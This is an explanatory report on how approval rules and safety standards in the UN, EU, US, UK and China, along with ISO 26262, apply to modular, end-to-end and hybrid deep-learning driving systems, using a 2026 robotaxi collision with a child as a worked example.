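# Compliance and verification demands on deep-learning driving systems, and their effect on architecture

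## What are end-to-end, modular and hybrid driving systems, and what does approving one involve?

A self-driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle using data from its sensors. Nearly all current systems use deep learning in some part. Engineers train a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on recorded driving or labelled street scenes, and the network's behaviour comes from that training rather than from hand-written rules. Developers differ in how much of the driving they give to such networks and in how they connect the parts. A modular system has separately specified parts that pass data to one another across defined interfaces. An end-to-end system uses one jointly trained network to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. A hybrid system combines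 a learned driver with separately engineered rules, checks or a second software stack.

Before such a vehicle goes on sale, either an authority or the manufacturer must declare, based on evidence, that it meets the rules. How developers build the software affects what evidence they can offer.

### A pedestrian behind a van

On 23 January 2026, a car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo, with nobody inside, hit a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. The US accident investigator's preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes her crossing quickly between two stopped vehicles as the car approached at 17 mph (27 km/h). She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at impact as under 6 mph.

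What happens inside the car in that second or two depends on its design. In a modular system, perception software first takes data from the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). It finds and classifies objects and estimates their speed, while a localisation module works out where the car is on its map. Prediction software extends each object's motion a few seconds ahead. A planner then picks a trajectory, which is a path with timings, and a controller turns it into steering and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives trajectories and bounding boxes (boxes drawn around objects, usually with a label and a speed attached) as typical of what passes between these stages.

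The child has no box at first. Then one appears, perhaps labelled "pedestrian", 12 metres ahead and moving towards the lane at 2 metres a second. The prediction module forecasts that she will enter the car's path, the planner produces a trajectory that stops before reaching her, and the car brakes. An inspector can read each of these steps in the log. If the car hits her anyway, the inspector can look for the step at fault. The box may have appeared late, the prediction module may have forecast that she would stop at the edge of the van, or the planner may have braked too gently.

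The boxes also discard information. The camera image shows a pair of feet under the van, but they may never become an object on the list, which leaves the planner with no access to them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes this as the interface problem that end-to-end driving was developed to solve. Engineers may tune perception for detection scores, which are only loosely related to good planning, and the planner then works from simplified and sometimes delayed data.

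A bare end-to-end system turns camera images into a trajectory without such stages. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the roadmap of an open-source driving-software project, describes a single network that has no traffic-light detector or lane detector and represents lights and lanes implicitly in its internal numbers. Engineers often train such a network by imitation, adjusting it until its output resembles what human drivers did in the same scenes. When the child appears, the change in the pixels changes the internal numbers, and if training has gone well, the new trajectory stops short of her.

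In an end-to-end system, the inspector can read the images, the trajectory and a very large set of unlabelled values between them. If the trajectory continues straight ahead, the inspector cannot tell from the log whether the network failed to detect the child or detected her and still produced a path that did not yield. Engineers can replay the scene with the child edited out and see whether the path changes. This experiment helps, but one replay is little evidence of how the network would behave on another street.

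A hybrid system runs other software alongside the same learned driver. In Autoware's version, separate "safety perception" software, which can use lidar and radar and can follow hand-written rules, independently detects what is around the car. A "safety guardian" compares the results with the learned driver's trajectory. If that trajectory continues past the van and the lidar detects something moving into the lane, the guardian can intervene before the trajectory reaches the controller. The inspector can read the proposed trajectory, the independent list of obstacles, the trajectory the car followed and, if the guardian uses rules, which rule applied, but the learned driver is as opaque as before. Lidar also can't see through a van, so in this scene the extra sensing mostly helps once part of the child is in view, unless engineers have also written a rule about slowing down beside things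 that could hide someone.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) presents the hybrid as a way to combine the readability of modules with a learned system's ability to handle complicated sensor data. Pratik Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, writes in *Compound AI* (2026) that the simple form of hybrid, an end-to-end model with guardrails around it, is safer than the model alone but still hard to inspect and validate. He is arguing for his own company's alternative, but his point about inspection follows from the design, because a guardrail acts on the network's output and doesn't change its internals.

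### Where one design shades into the next

Modular systems can now include neural networks as well as hand-written rules. Autoware's default software is a modular, rule-based stack, but many of its perception modules already use neural networks. The table shows the range from hand-written modules to a single network. It leaves out any checks a hybrid might add.

| Design | What passes between the parts | What an inspector could read as the child appears |
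|---|---|---|
| Hand-written modules | Labelled boxes, map position, trajectory | All of these, and the code that connects them |
| Modules with a learned planner | The same | Everything the planner receives and the trajectory it returns, but no rule linking them |
| Learned perception and learned planner with a fixed interface | Scene data in the format that the planner requires | The scene data and the trajectory, but neither network's workings |
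| One jointly trained network with readable outputs | Unlabelled internal values, with boxes, maps or forecasts decoded from them | The decoded boxes and forecasts, which may be only part of what shaped the trajectory |
| One network that outputs only a path | Nothing outside the network | Sensor data and trajectory |

A chain of neural modules differs from an end-to-end system mostly in how it is trained. When engineers train perception by itself, they score the bounding boxes it produces. In joint training, they score the final trajectory, and the error is passed back through planning and prediction into perception, adjusting every layer to improve the driving. The system may still produce readable boxes, but engineers can no longer count on being able to replace one part without changing the others, an ability that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* lists among the advantages of a modular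 pipeline.

Guan and colleagues complain that "end-to-end" now has too many meanings. Early systems mapped camera images directly to steering commands. Later ones keep a good deal of internal structure. UniAD, for example, is a research network that detects and tracks objects, maps the road and forecasts motion before producing a plan. The survey by Guan and colleagues therefore defines a system as end-to-end if its developers optimise the whole mapping for the final driving action, a definition that covers both kinds. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) draws the same contrast between methods that leave out perception and prediction steps and methods that learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks, partly to make the network easier to interpret.

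People who agree on how a system works can still label it differently. Autoware calls VAD, a network that maps six camera images to trajectories, monolithic, while Guan and colleagues class it among systems with structured intermediate representations. McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* uses "modular" for end-to-end designs in which developers train separate perception and planning models together.

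Readable outputs may not show an inspector why a car took a particular path. Developers can validate the outputs themselves independently, as McKinsey says, but in the design that Agarwal describes, the part that generates trajectories receives unlabelled values directly from the shared network as well as the decoded tracks and map. A log from such a car could show a correct box around a child and a wrong trajectory caused by the unlabelled values. Some recent networks can also produce a sentence explaining the manoeuvre, but nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the path.

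### Who is driving, and where

How much evidence a developer needs depends heavily on whether a human must supervise the system. The usual scale is SAE J3016, published by the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise and stays responsible. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), UNECE's international rules for approving these driver assistance systems, states that they assist the driver and never replace the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system asks. At Level 4, nobody has to, and the car must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere and in any conditions.

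If a Level 2 car does not brake for the child behind the van, the driver is supposed to. A Level 3 car has to brake without help, because its occupant may be reading and there is no time to ask them to take over. The Santa Monica car, which Waymo describes as Level 4, had no occupant. McKinsey reports that many in the industry expect "Level 2+" systems, a trade name for more capable supervised driving, to spread faster than driverless ones, partly because a supervising human reduces the burden of proving full system safety. A developer with an opaque network can therefore keep using it by having a human driver supervise it.

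The stated conditions are the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other circumstances the system is designed for. Under the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer sets these limits, and the system must recognise them and bring the car to a safe stop when it reaches one. A developer whose ODD is restricted to motorways has to show much less about how the system handles parked vans and children than one whose ODD includes school streets at drop-off time.

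### Verification, validation and approval

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification is adequate for the real world.

The original 2022 text of the EU regulation covers the van case. When a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, the system must reduce the car's speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Verifying this is fairly simple in principle. Testers pull a dummy out from behind a van on a test track many times and measure the reduction. Validation means judging whether 20 km/h is the right requirement, since a car that approaches at 50 km/h and hits the child at 30 km/h meets it. The regulation partly addresses this by also requiring the system to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but no single measurement can show whether it has anticipated enough.

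The same distinction applies to the Santa Monica case. On Waymo's figures, the car slowed by at least 11 mph (about 18 km/h), which is close to the European number, though European law does not apply in California. Waymo adds that, by its own model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison appears to assume the same approach speed for the human, so it is evidence about braking but offers little evidence about whether 17 mph was sensible there. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, and what behaviour Waymo intended in such places. A car can do exactly what its developers specified and still not be cautious enough.

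Certification is the formal statement that a product meets stated requirements, and countries differ over who makes that statement. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. The EU application for a driverless system includes a description of the ODD, block diagrams, an outline of the software architecture, and the manufacturer's own verification and validation, including the uncertainty of the results. The authority, or a testing body acting for it, then uses spot checks and tests to establish whether the safety argument meets the requirements and whether the manufacturer built what the documents describe. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

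The United States uses self-certification, so NHTSA does not approve or certify vehicles. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the applicable federal standards and must keep them free of safety defects. NHTSA tests a selection of vehicles and investigates problems. It opened its Waymo investigation five days after the collision, and the investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles already in service.

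Much of the evidence in either arrangement can take the form of a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists its ingredients as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Developers applying under UN Regulation No. 185 will have to supply a safety case. The regulation is part of a package for automated driving adopted in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. In the van example, the top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles. The narrower claims below it would be that the car slows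 where someone could be hidden, registers a half-visible child quickly and then brakes hard enough. A developer of a modular system can support the claim about registering the child with measurements of the perception module, but a developer whose network outputs only a path cannot measure that step separately and must argue from how the whole car behaves.

### Do compliance demands favour one architecture?

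That difference raises the main question of whether, and how, the need to satisfy regulators and safety standards pushes developers towards one architecture. Compliance has this effect only where a developer would otherwise have built something different. An association between compliance demands and architecture would not be enough to show this, because developers also have other reasons for their choices. Autoware's stated reasons for adding lidar and radar beside a learned driver include fog, heavy snow and sun glare, which would matter even if no regulator existed. McKinsey attributes the move towards end-to-end systems largely to their ability to handle situations that engineers never anticipated.

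The text of a regulation could affect architecture by prescribing a design, excluding one, or requiring documents that only some designs can supply. UN Regulation No. 171 describes its provisions as technologically neutral, and the EU form calls for an outline of the architecture without naming a preferred one. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group on automated driving consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. The summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes such a system as a single AI model performing the entire driving task, so the dispute over what "end-to-end" means could have legal consequences.

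Engineering standards can also shape a design, even where the law does not name it, for instance if their methods assume that engineers can divide a system into parts and write a requirement for each.

Cost may matter more than either, because one lawful design can need far more testing and simulation than another to show that it is safe. McKinsey counts safety validation among the major costs of automated driving. In its informal survey of more than 40 industry leaders in November 2025, 23% named safety assurance as the top challenge for driver assistance, the most common answer. The sample is small, and McKinsey did not ask whether anyone had changed an architecture because of safety assurance.

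The remaining route is liability. After a collision, a manufacturer may have to explain to a court, an insurer or an investigator why the car did not stop. Japan's paper lists difficulty in finding root causes as a concern about end-to-end systems. A manufacturer that expects to have to give such an explanation might pay for readable intermediate outputs, or for a separate checker that keeps its own log, even if no rule required them.

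## What does the law require a developer to show?

The UN rules for automated driving and the EU regulation set a level of safety and leave the developer to argue that its system reaches it. Neither prescribes or bans an architecture, but developers of end-to-end systems still have difficulty meeting the detailed requirements for documentation, recording and testing.

### The two UN texts of June 2026

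On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree common vehicle rules, voted for two companion texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The UN Regulation falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The GTR falls under the 1998 Agreement, which involves no mutual recognition, so China can take part, as can the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

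Sources differ on which levels of automation the rules cover. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview on a legal blog, puts the lower limit at Level 3, while NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a framework for Levels 4 and 5. A lower limit of Level 3 fits the drafting work better. Proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs in autumn 2026 deal with how a system hands control back to a "fallback user", a role that exists only where a person may have to take over. Supervised Level 2 systems have their own rules, chiefly UN Regulation No. 171.

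Connected Automated Driving reports that the central requirement is for the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. In the case of the child behind the van, the standard arguably covers the car's approach speed as well as its braking, since a careful driver slows down beside something that could hide a child.

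Draft guidance on paragraph 3.2.3(b) of Regulation 185, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would achieve, allowing for national differences, and the guidance does not favour any method in advance. A manufacturer could compare its system's crash rate with that of human drivers, or simulate how an attentive driver would have handled the same situation, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica collision. These methods can give different answers, so the authority has to assess the manufacturer's comparison as well as the car.

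Most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. It must run a safety management system covering the product's whole life, and UN News reports that this system will face audits. In practice, the system is the set of procedures a company uses to find hazards, decide whether a software version is fit for release, and send reports of problems on the road to its engineers. For a deep-learning driving system, the procedures would also have to cover the choice of training data, because that data determines much of the car's behaviour.

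The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. Sidley points out that the GTR sets no single performance figure for the safety case to meet. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that both texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session report. This choice affects architecture because a safety case favours developers with readable intermediate outputs, as the van example showed, whereas a pass/fail track test treats every design alike, since the tester sees only what the car does.

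According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), validation must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and the manufacturer must show that its test environments are credible. One way to show this for a simulator is to drive the same manoeuvre on a track and in software and compare the results. This is likely to be more work for a network that takes in camera images than for a hand-written planner. Engineers can test the planner with a list of simulated objects, but the network needs simulated images realistic enough that it reacts to them as it would to real ones.

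An assessor then runs confirmatory tests. Under a proposed explanation of paragraph 8.3.3.1, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor can choose scenarios with the developer's safety claims in mind, use simulation, and test at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). If a developer claims that its car slows for hidden pedestrians, the assessor can ask to see it do so. The regulation also specifies some of what the car may encounter. A table in Annex 5 lists the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, as experts noted in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

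In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out that some requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provision in section 8, and that some assessment provisions in section 8 have no matching requirement. Until governments fix this, two authorities could reasonably ask the same developer for different evidence.

The duties continue after sale. Vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving, and manufacturers must monitor and report on how their vehicles perform. Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has looked for earlier warning signs. In an October 2026 paper, it tested how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary driving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle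 ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

Measurements like these suit an opaque system because they depend on how the car moves, not on what its software computes. But the drivers in SHRP2 were human, and a network may get into dangerous situations in other ways. The Commission has also proposed that manufacturers keep an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Cars in a fleet often run copies of the same network, so if one has a flaw, the others probably have it too.

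### When the UN texts take effect, and for whom

As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 binds nobody. It was still a draft in a legal notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. The earliest it can enter into force is therefore about 30 January 2027, although UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. It will then apply to every party that has neither objected nor given notice that it won't yet apply it. The EU takes UN regulations into its own system either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to EU legislation, as the European Commission (2025) explains.

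Once the regulation takes effect, countries that apply it are supposed to recognise each other's approvals. At a January 2026 session of the UN working party on automated vehicles, Switzerland asked whether the provision on authorities' competence also covers authorities that merely receive an approval. The UK's representative answered that it covers only those that grant one. A developer with an unusual design may therefore need to convince only one expert authority.

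GTR No. 26 became a formal global regulation with the June vote, but it places duties on governments, not manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 Agreement should start a national process to adopt some or all of the text. A party that concludes it can't do so notifies the World Forum in writing and explains why. Guidance on both texts is unfinished and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

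### The EU regulation already in force

Developers of fully driverless vehicles can already apply for EU approval under the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, whose current version dates from 24 March 2026. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or on a fixed route between two points, as well as cars that park themselves (automated valet parking).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made the latest changes, allowing manufacturers to sell valet-parking cars in unlimited numbers. The other uses remain under a small-series scheme, limited to 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type a year across the Union. The conditions for valet parking are correspondingly strict. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that are in its path, cross it or cut in. The approval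 authority sets the pass and fail criteria. By contrast, the street rule for hidden pedestrians requires only a reduction in impact speed.

For overall safety, the regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of available data on accidents, careful human driving and the state of the art. A footnote suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours.

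*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, stresses that that number is only an example, not a legal limit. The number comes from aggregate EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and doesn't account for how a careful driver performs. A manufacturer can use deaths per kilometre or per trip instead, or a qualitative measure, but it must justify the comparison. For example, a shuttle on a quiet campus shouldn't get credit for being safer than cars on rural main roads.

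### Can an end-to-end developer fill in the form?

Annex I of the EU regulation is the information document that a manufacturer completes to apply for type approval. The March amendment left it unchanged. The document is designed for systems that can be described by their functions and logic, so it is unclear what a developer should write when the system is a single neural network.

Under entry 17.2.1, the manufacturer must set out the system's main functions, its "functional architecture". According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the manufacturer should describe at a high level how these functions collect and interpret data, deal with contradictory information and decide what to do. They add that breaking functions down into smaller ones "can be useful", but they don't say it is compulsory. A function here is something the system does, and it need not have its own software. The developer of an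 end-to-end system can truthfully list "detects pedestrians" and "gives way to them", then state that one network does both. The entry would be complete, but an authority could learn little from it about how the network makes the car give way.

Entry 17.6.2, an outline of the software architecture, is easier to complete. The regulation gives a block diagram as an example, and the developer of an end-to-end system can draw one showing the sensors, the network, any checks on the trajectory, and the controller. It will have fewer blocks than a diagram of a modular system, but the form sets no minimum number.

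Entry 17.6.3 is awkwardly worded: "Means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". For hand-written software, a developer might answer with requirements, design documents and code reviews. A trained network's logic comes from training, so a reasonable answer would describe the training data, the objective that engineers optimised, and the tests they used to choose between versions. The entry doesn't exclude such an answer, but authorities might disagree about how much of this information they need.

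The hardest requirement to meet is paragraph 3.3.1 in the second part of Annex III, which calls for a list of every input and its working range, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". A modular developer can write that a higher measured speed makes the planner leave a longer gap. Nobody can write a similar description for a single pixel, because a camera image consists of millions of pixel values and the effect of each depends on the others. If "variable" means the whole feed from the front camera, the developer can describe what the camera contributes and report what the car does when something blocks it. The guidance supports this looser reading because it calls for high-level descriptions, but it isn't binding.

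These requirements do not amount to a ban on learning systems. The regulation requires a description of the data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented", so its drafters anticipated such systems, including ones that keep learning. *UN automated driving regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes UN Regulation 185 as technology-neutral and performance-based.

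A bare network that outputs nothing but a path would struggle all the same, because of what the car itself has to do under Annex II:

- It must record when a lane change starts, ends or is abandoned and when emergency operation begins, with the reason "as appropriate". A network that outputs only a path has no internal event called a lane change. The developer has to train it to announce one, or write separate software that recognises one from the trajectory.
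- It must detect the rain, fog, light levels and types of road that mark the limits of its ODD.
- It must diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the whole driving task.
- Where a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. A modular developer can show that the planner never receives a pedestrian's age or sex. Camera images can reveal both, so an end-to-end developer would need to test whether they change the path.

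The regulation therefore permits one network to do the driving, but it requires the car's software to output more than a path. It allows a developer to meet these duties with either extra outputs from the same network or separate monitors around it. Separate monitors would make the system more like the hybrid designs described earlier.

### What approval leaves open

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the EU regulation handles systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. Eriksson starts from three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the difficulty of interpreting machine learning even with access and skill. He extends these to cover behaviour that emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment such as a street.

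The regulation addresses secrecy and lack of skill fairly directly. Manufacturers may keep confidential documents but must open them for inspection, and the staff who assess a system must have the relevant expertise. The regulation has no comparable way to make a network readable. Eriksson finds that regulators instead limit where the system may operate, test the whole system's behaviour in scenarios rather than the mechanisms of particular components, and rely on road testing and surveillance after sale. In his view, this last change dissolves the boundary between testing and deployment. He concludes that the uncertainties are never resolved within type approval and that both the rules and the technology are continually adjusted once vehicles are on the market, which on his account makes the public subjects in an experiment.

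Much of the regulation supports him. The form has an entry for the uncertainty of the manufacturer's results, and an authority that grants approval is judging the remaining risk acceptable despite that uncertainty. The example target is one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving 12 hours a day would take about a year and a half to drive that many hours, and one death or none in that time would still be weak evidence of the true rate. A developer without a large fleet already running elsewhere can't confirm such a figure by driving before it sells in Europe.

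But "never" is too strong. Testers can establish before sale that a car stops for a dummy on a parking ramp, and the valet-parking rules require such tests. Tighter limits on the ODD let tests cover a larger share of the relevant situations. His point about components also needs some qualification, since the authority also reviews the functional description and makes spot checks. The main unresolved questions are how often rare failures occur and how the system behaves in scenes that nobody thought to test. Ordinary cars and medicines also reach the market with rare failures undiscovered.

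For most uses, the cap on registrations at least limits the size of the experiment. How much can be learned from it depends on the monitoring. The Commission's guidance includes templates for short-term and periodic reports, and regular reports can show, for example, that a fleet brakes late near parked vans. If an opaque neural network drives the vehicles, the reports may not show why, and the manufacturer then has to find a remedy without being sure of the cause.

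### The United States

American law relies on self-certification and requires much less before sale. Many of the federal safety standards assume a human driver, and none yet specifies how an automated system must drive. The maker of a driverless car with ordinary controls can therefore meet them without showing the government anything about the car's software.

NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated systems, which it expects to become one or more federal standards. Holland & Knight (2026) report a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to support a national standard and replace differing state rules. By statute, the requirements must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", with objective test procedures. Safety cases will be hard to reconcile with this, because accepting one is a matter of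 judgement. The demand for objectivity may suit end-to-end developers, because an objective test of how a car drives does not depend on how its software is built.

Vehicles that don't meet existing standards, for example because they lack manual controls, need an exemption, and NHTSA can set conditions on it in advance. Since June 2025 the agency has taken a more flexible approach to commercial exemptions. It attaches an operational authorisation to each one, which might initially cover only a small, low-speed service, and can revise the terms as the system develops or safety problems appear. This looks much like the continuous adjustment that Eriksson describes in Europe, except that NHTSA openly presents it as its method. The agency has also proposed changing several standards so that vehicles without manual controls no longer need features such as a gear-position display.

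For everything else, the main source of evidence is crashes. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems or Level 2 assistance. From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated systems and 787 involving Level 2. The counts can't show which is safer because they don't include the distance driven. But by July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies under the revised order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

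On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also opened a docket for new guidance, its first since 2017. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says drafts will appear chapter by chapter. Comments close on 31 July 2027 unless the agency extends the period. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters that include safety management systems, safety cases, verification and validation, and monitoring. The guidance for American developers may therefore soon cover much the same evidence as Regulation 185, but it will be voluntary. The United States' vote for GTR No. 26 commits it to a national process but not to any particular rule.

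### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving on top of vehicle approval. The test is whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, not how its software works. Ministers must issue a statement of safety principles that aims for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, nearly the same phrase as in the UN texts. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how it drives. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on secondary legislation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the scheme fully in the second half of 2027.

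An end-to-end developer can obtain authorisation with evidence about how its system behaves, but the responsible company has to deal with the authorities when a car breaks a traffic rule. This adds to the liability pressure described earlier.

China voted for GTR No. 26, and it requires vehicle makers to obtain government admission before selling a model. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the national system, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs. Those provisions could be fixed tests, which would apply equally to all designs, or requirements for closer documentation of the software, which would affect some designs more than others. The difference matters to any developer hoping to reuse a European safety case in China.

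### The regimes side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026 for systems that drive without supervision.

| Jurisdiction | What the developer must show | To whom | When | Rules on internal design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries applying UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful driver, through an audited management system, a safety case, credible tests and monitoring | The approval authority | Before sale and throughout service; in force from about 30 January 2027 at the earliest | Technology-neutral; the developer must describe the system |
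| European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk compared with manual driving in similar services, plus specified behaviour in scenarios | A national approval authority or its technical service | Before sale, with reports afterwards; in force now | No design banned; the form covers functions, software outline, logic and the effect of inputs |
| United States | Compliance with existing vehicle standards; further evidence for an exemption | Nobody in advance, unless the vehicle needs an exemption; NHTSA afterwards | Self-certification before sale, crash reports afterwards; driving standard in preparation | None in current standards; guidance is voluntary |
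| Great Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Ability to drive safely and legally, judged against safety principles | The government, which authorises the vehicle | Before use as a self-driving vehicle, with continuing duties; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | The statutory test concerns capability |
| China | Requirements based on the draft of GTR No. 26, with more detailed national provisions | The national government | Before sale | Depends on the national provisions; GTR No. 26 itself binds governments only |

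## Why do neural networks fit badly into automotive safety standards?

Most of the laws described above leave developers to decide how to argue that a vehicle is safe. For conventional car electronics, engineers usually build that argument by following ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, whose current edition dates from 2018. It covers harm caused by malfunctions, such as a failed steering computer or a mistake in the braking code. Part 6 sets out what software teams should specify, review and test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that the standard requires evidence about individual software components as well as the whole system. Engineers can't produce some of that evidence for a trained network.

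In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) gave an early account of the mismatch, finding five problems across the ten parts of the 2011 edition. The standard defined hazards too narrowly and did not cover faults specific to machine learning. It assumed a complete specification, whereas machine learning uses a training set. It also assumed that a system is made of stable components, and many of its software techniques made sense only for hand-written code. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) then assessed Part 6 requirement by requirement in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*.

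### From hazard analysis to integration

Engineers draw the ISO 26262 sequence as a V. Down the left side, they turn hazards into safety goals, goals into requirements and requirements into a software design, checking each step against the one before. Up the right side, they test the smallest pieces of software, then the pieces together, then the vehicle. The function "detect a pedestrian" is hard to fit into almost every step.

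Safety work starts with hazard analysis, where a team can identify a hazard such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path" without knowing what kind of software will detect pedestrians. But ISO 26262 counts something as a hazard only if malfunctioning behaviour causes it. A dead camera is clearly a malfunction. Engineers can argue about whether anything has malfunctioned if the camera and computer work perfectly but the network gives a child behind a van too low a score. Salay and colleagues also pointed to hazards that involve no malfunction, such as a driver who trusts the assistance so much that they stop watching the road.

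The team then rates each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how likely the situation is (E1 to E4), and controllability, meaning how hard it is for the driver to prevent the harm (C1 to C3). These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how strict development must be. In the standard's table, reproduced in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), the level depends on the sum of the three numbers. Ten gives ASIL D, the strictest level, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", and needs no special safety process.

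Missing a pedestrian on a busy street could rate S3, E4 and C3 in a car with nobody at the wheel, which makes it ASIL D. If an attentive driver could easily brake, controllability is rated C1 and the level drops to ASIL B. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues explain in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the standard defines controllability by the driver's timely reactions, so it has no direct meaning in a driverless car. A team can assume the worst and enter C3 every time. Shinde and colleagues, some of whom work for the truck developer Torc Robotics, propose to standards bodies measuring how reliably the car can hand over to a fallback system and how well other road users can anticipate its movements. The difficulty of rating controllability without a driver affects hand-written software as much as neural networks.

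The safety requirement is also hard to write. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" depends on a definition of "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki offer a sufficient condition, that a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is very likely a pedestrian. This excludes a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a van. They also offer a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, but many litter bins meet it too. The two rules can't classify an object that meets the height limit but doesn't match the description of a body. Adding more rules doesn't close the gap, because "leg" and "head" would also need definitions in terms of pixels.

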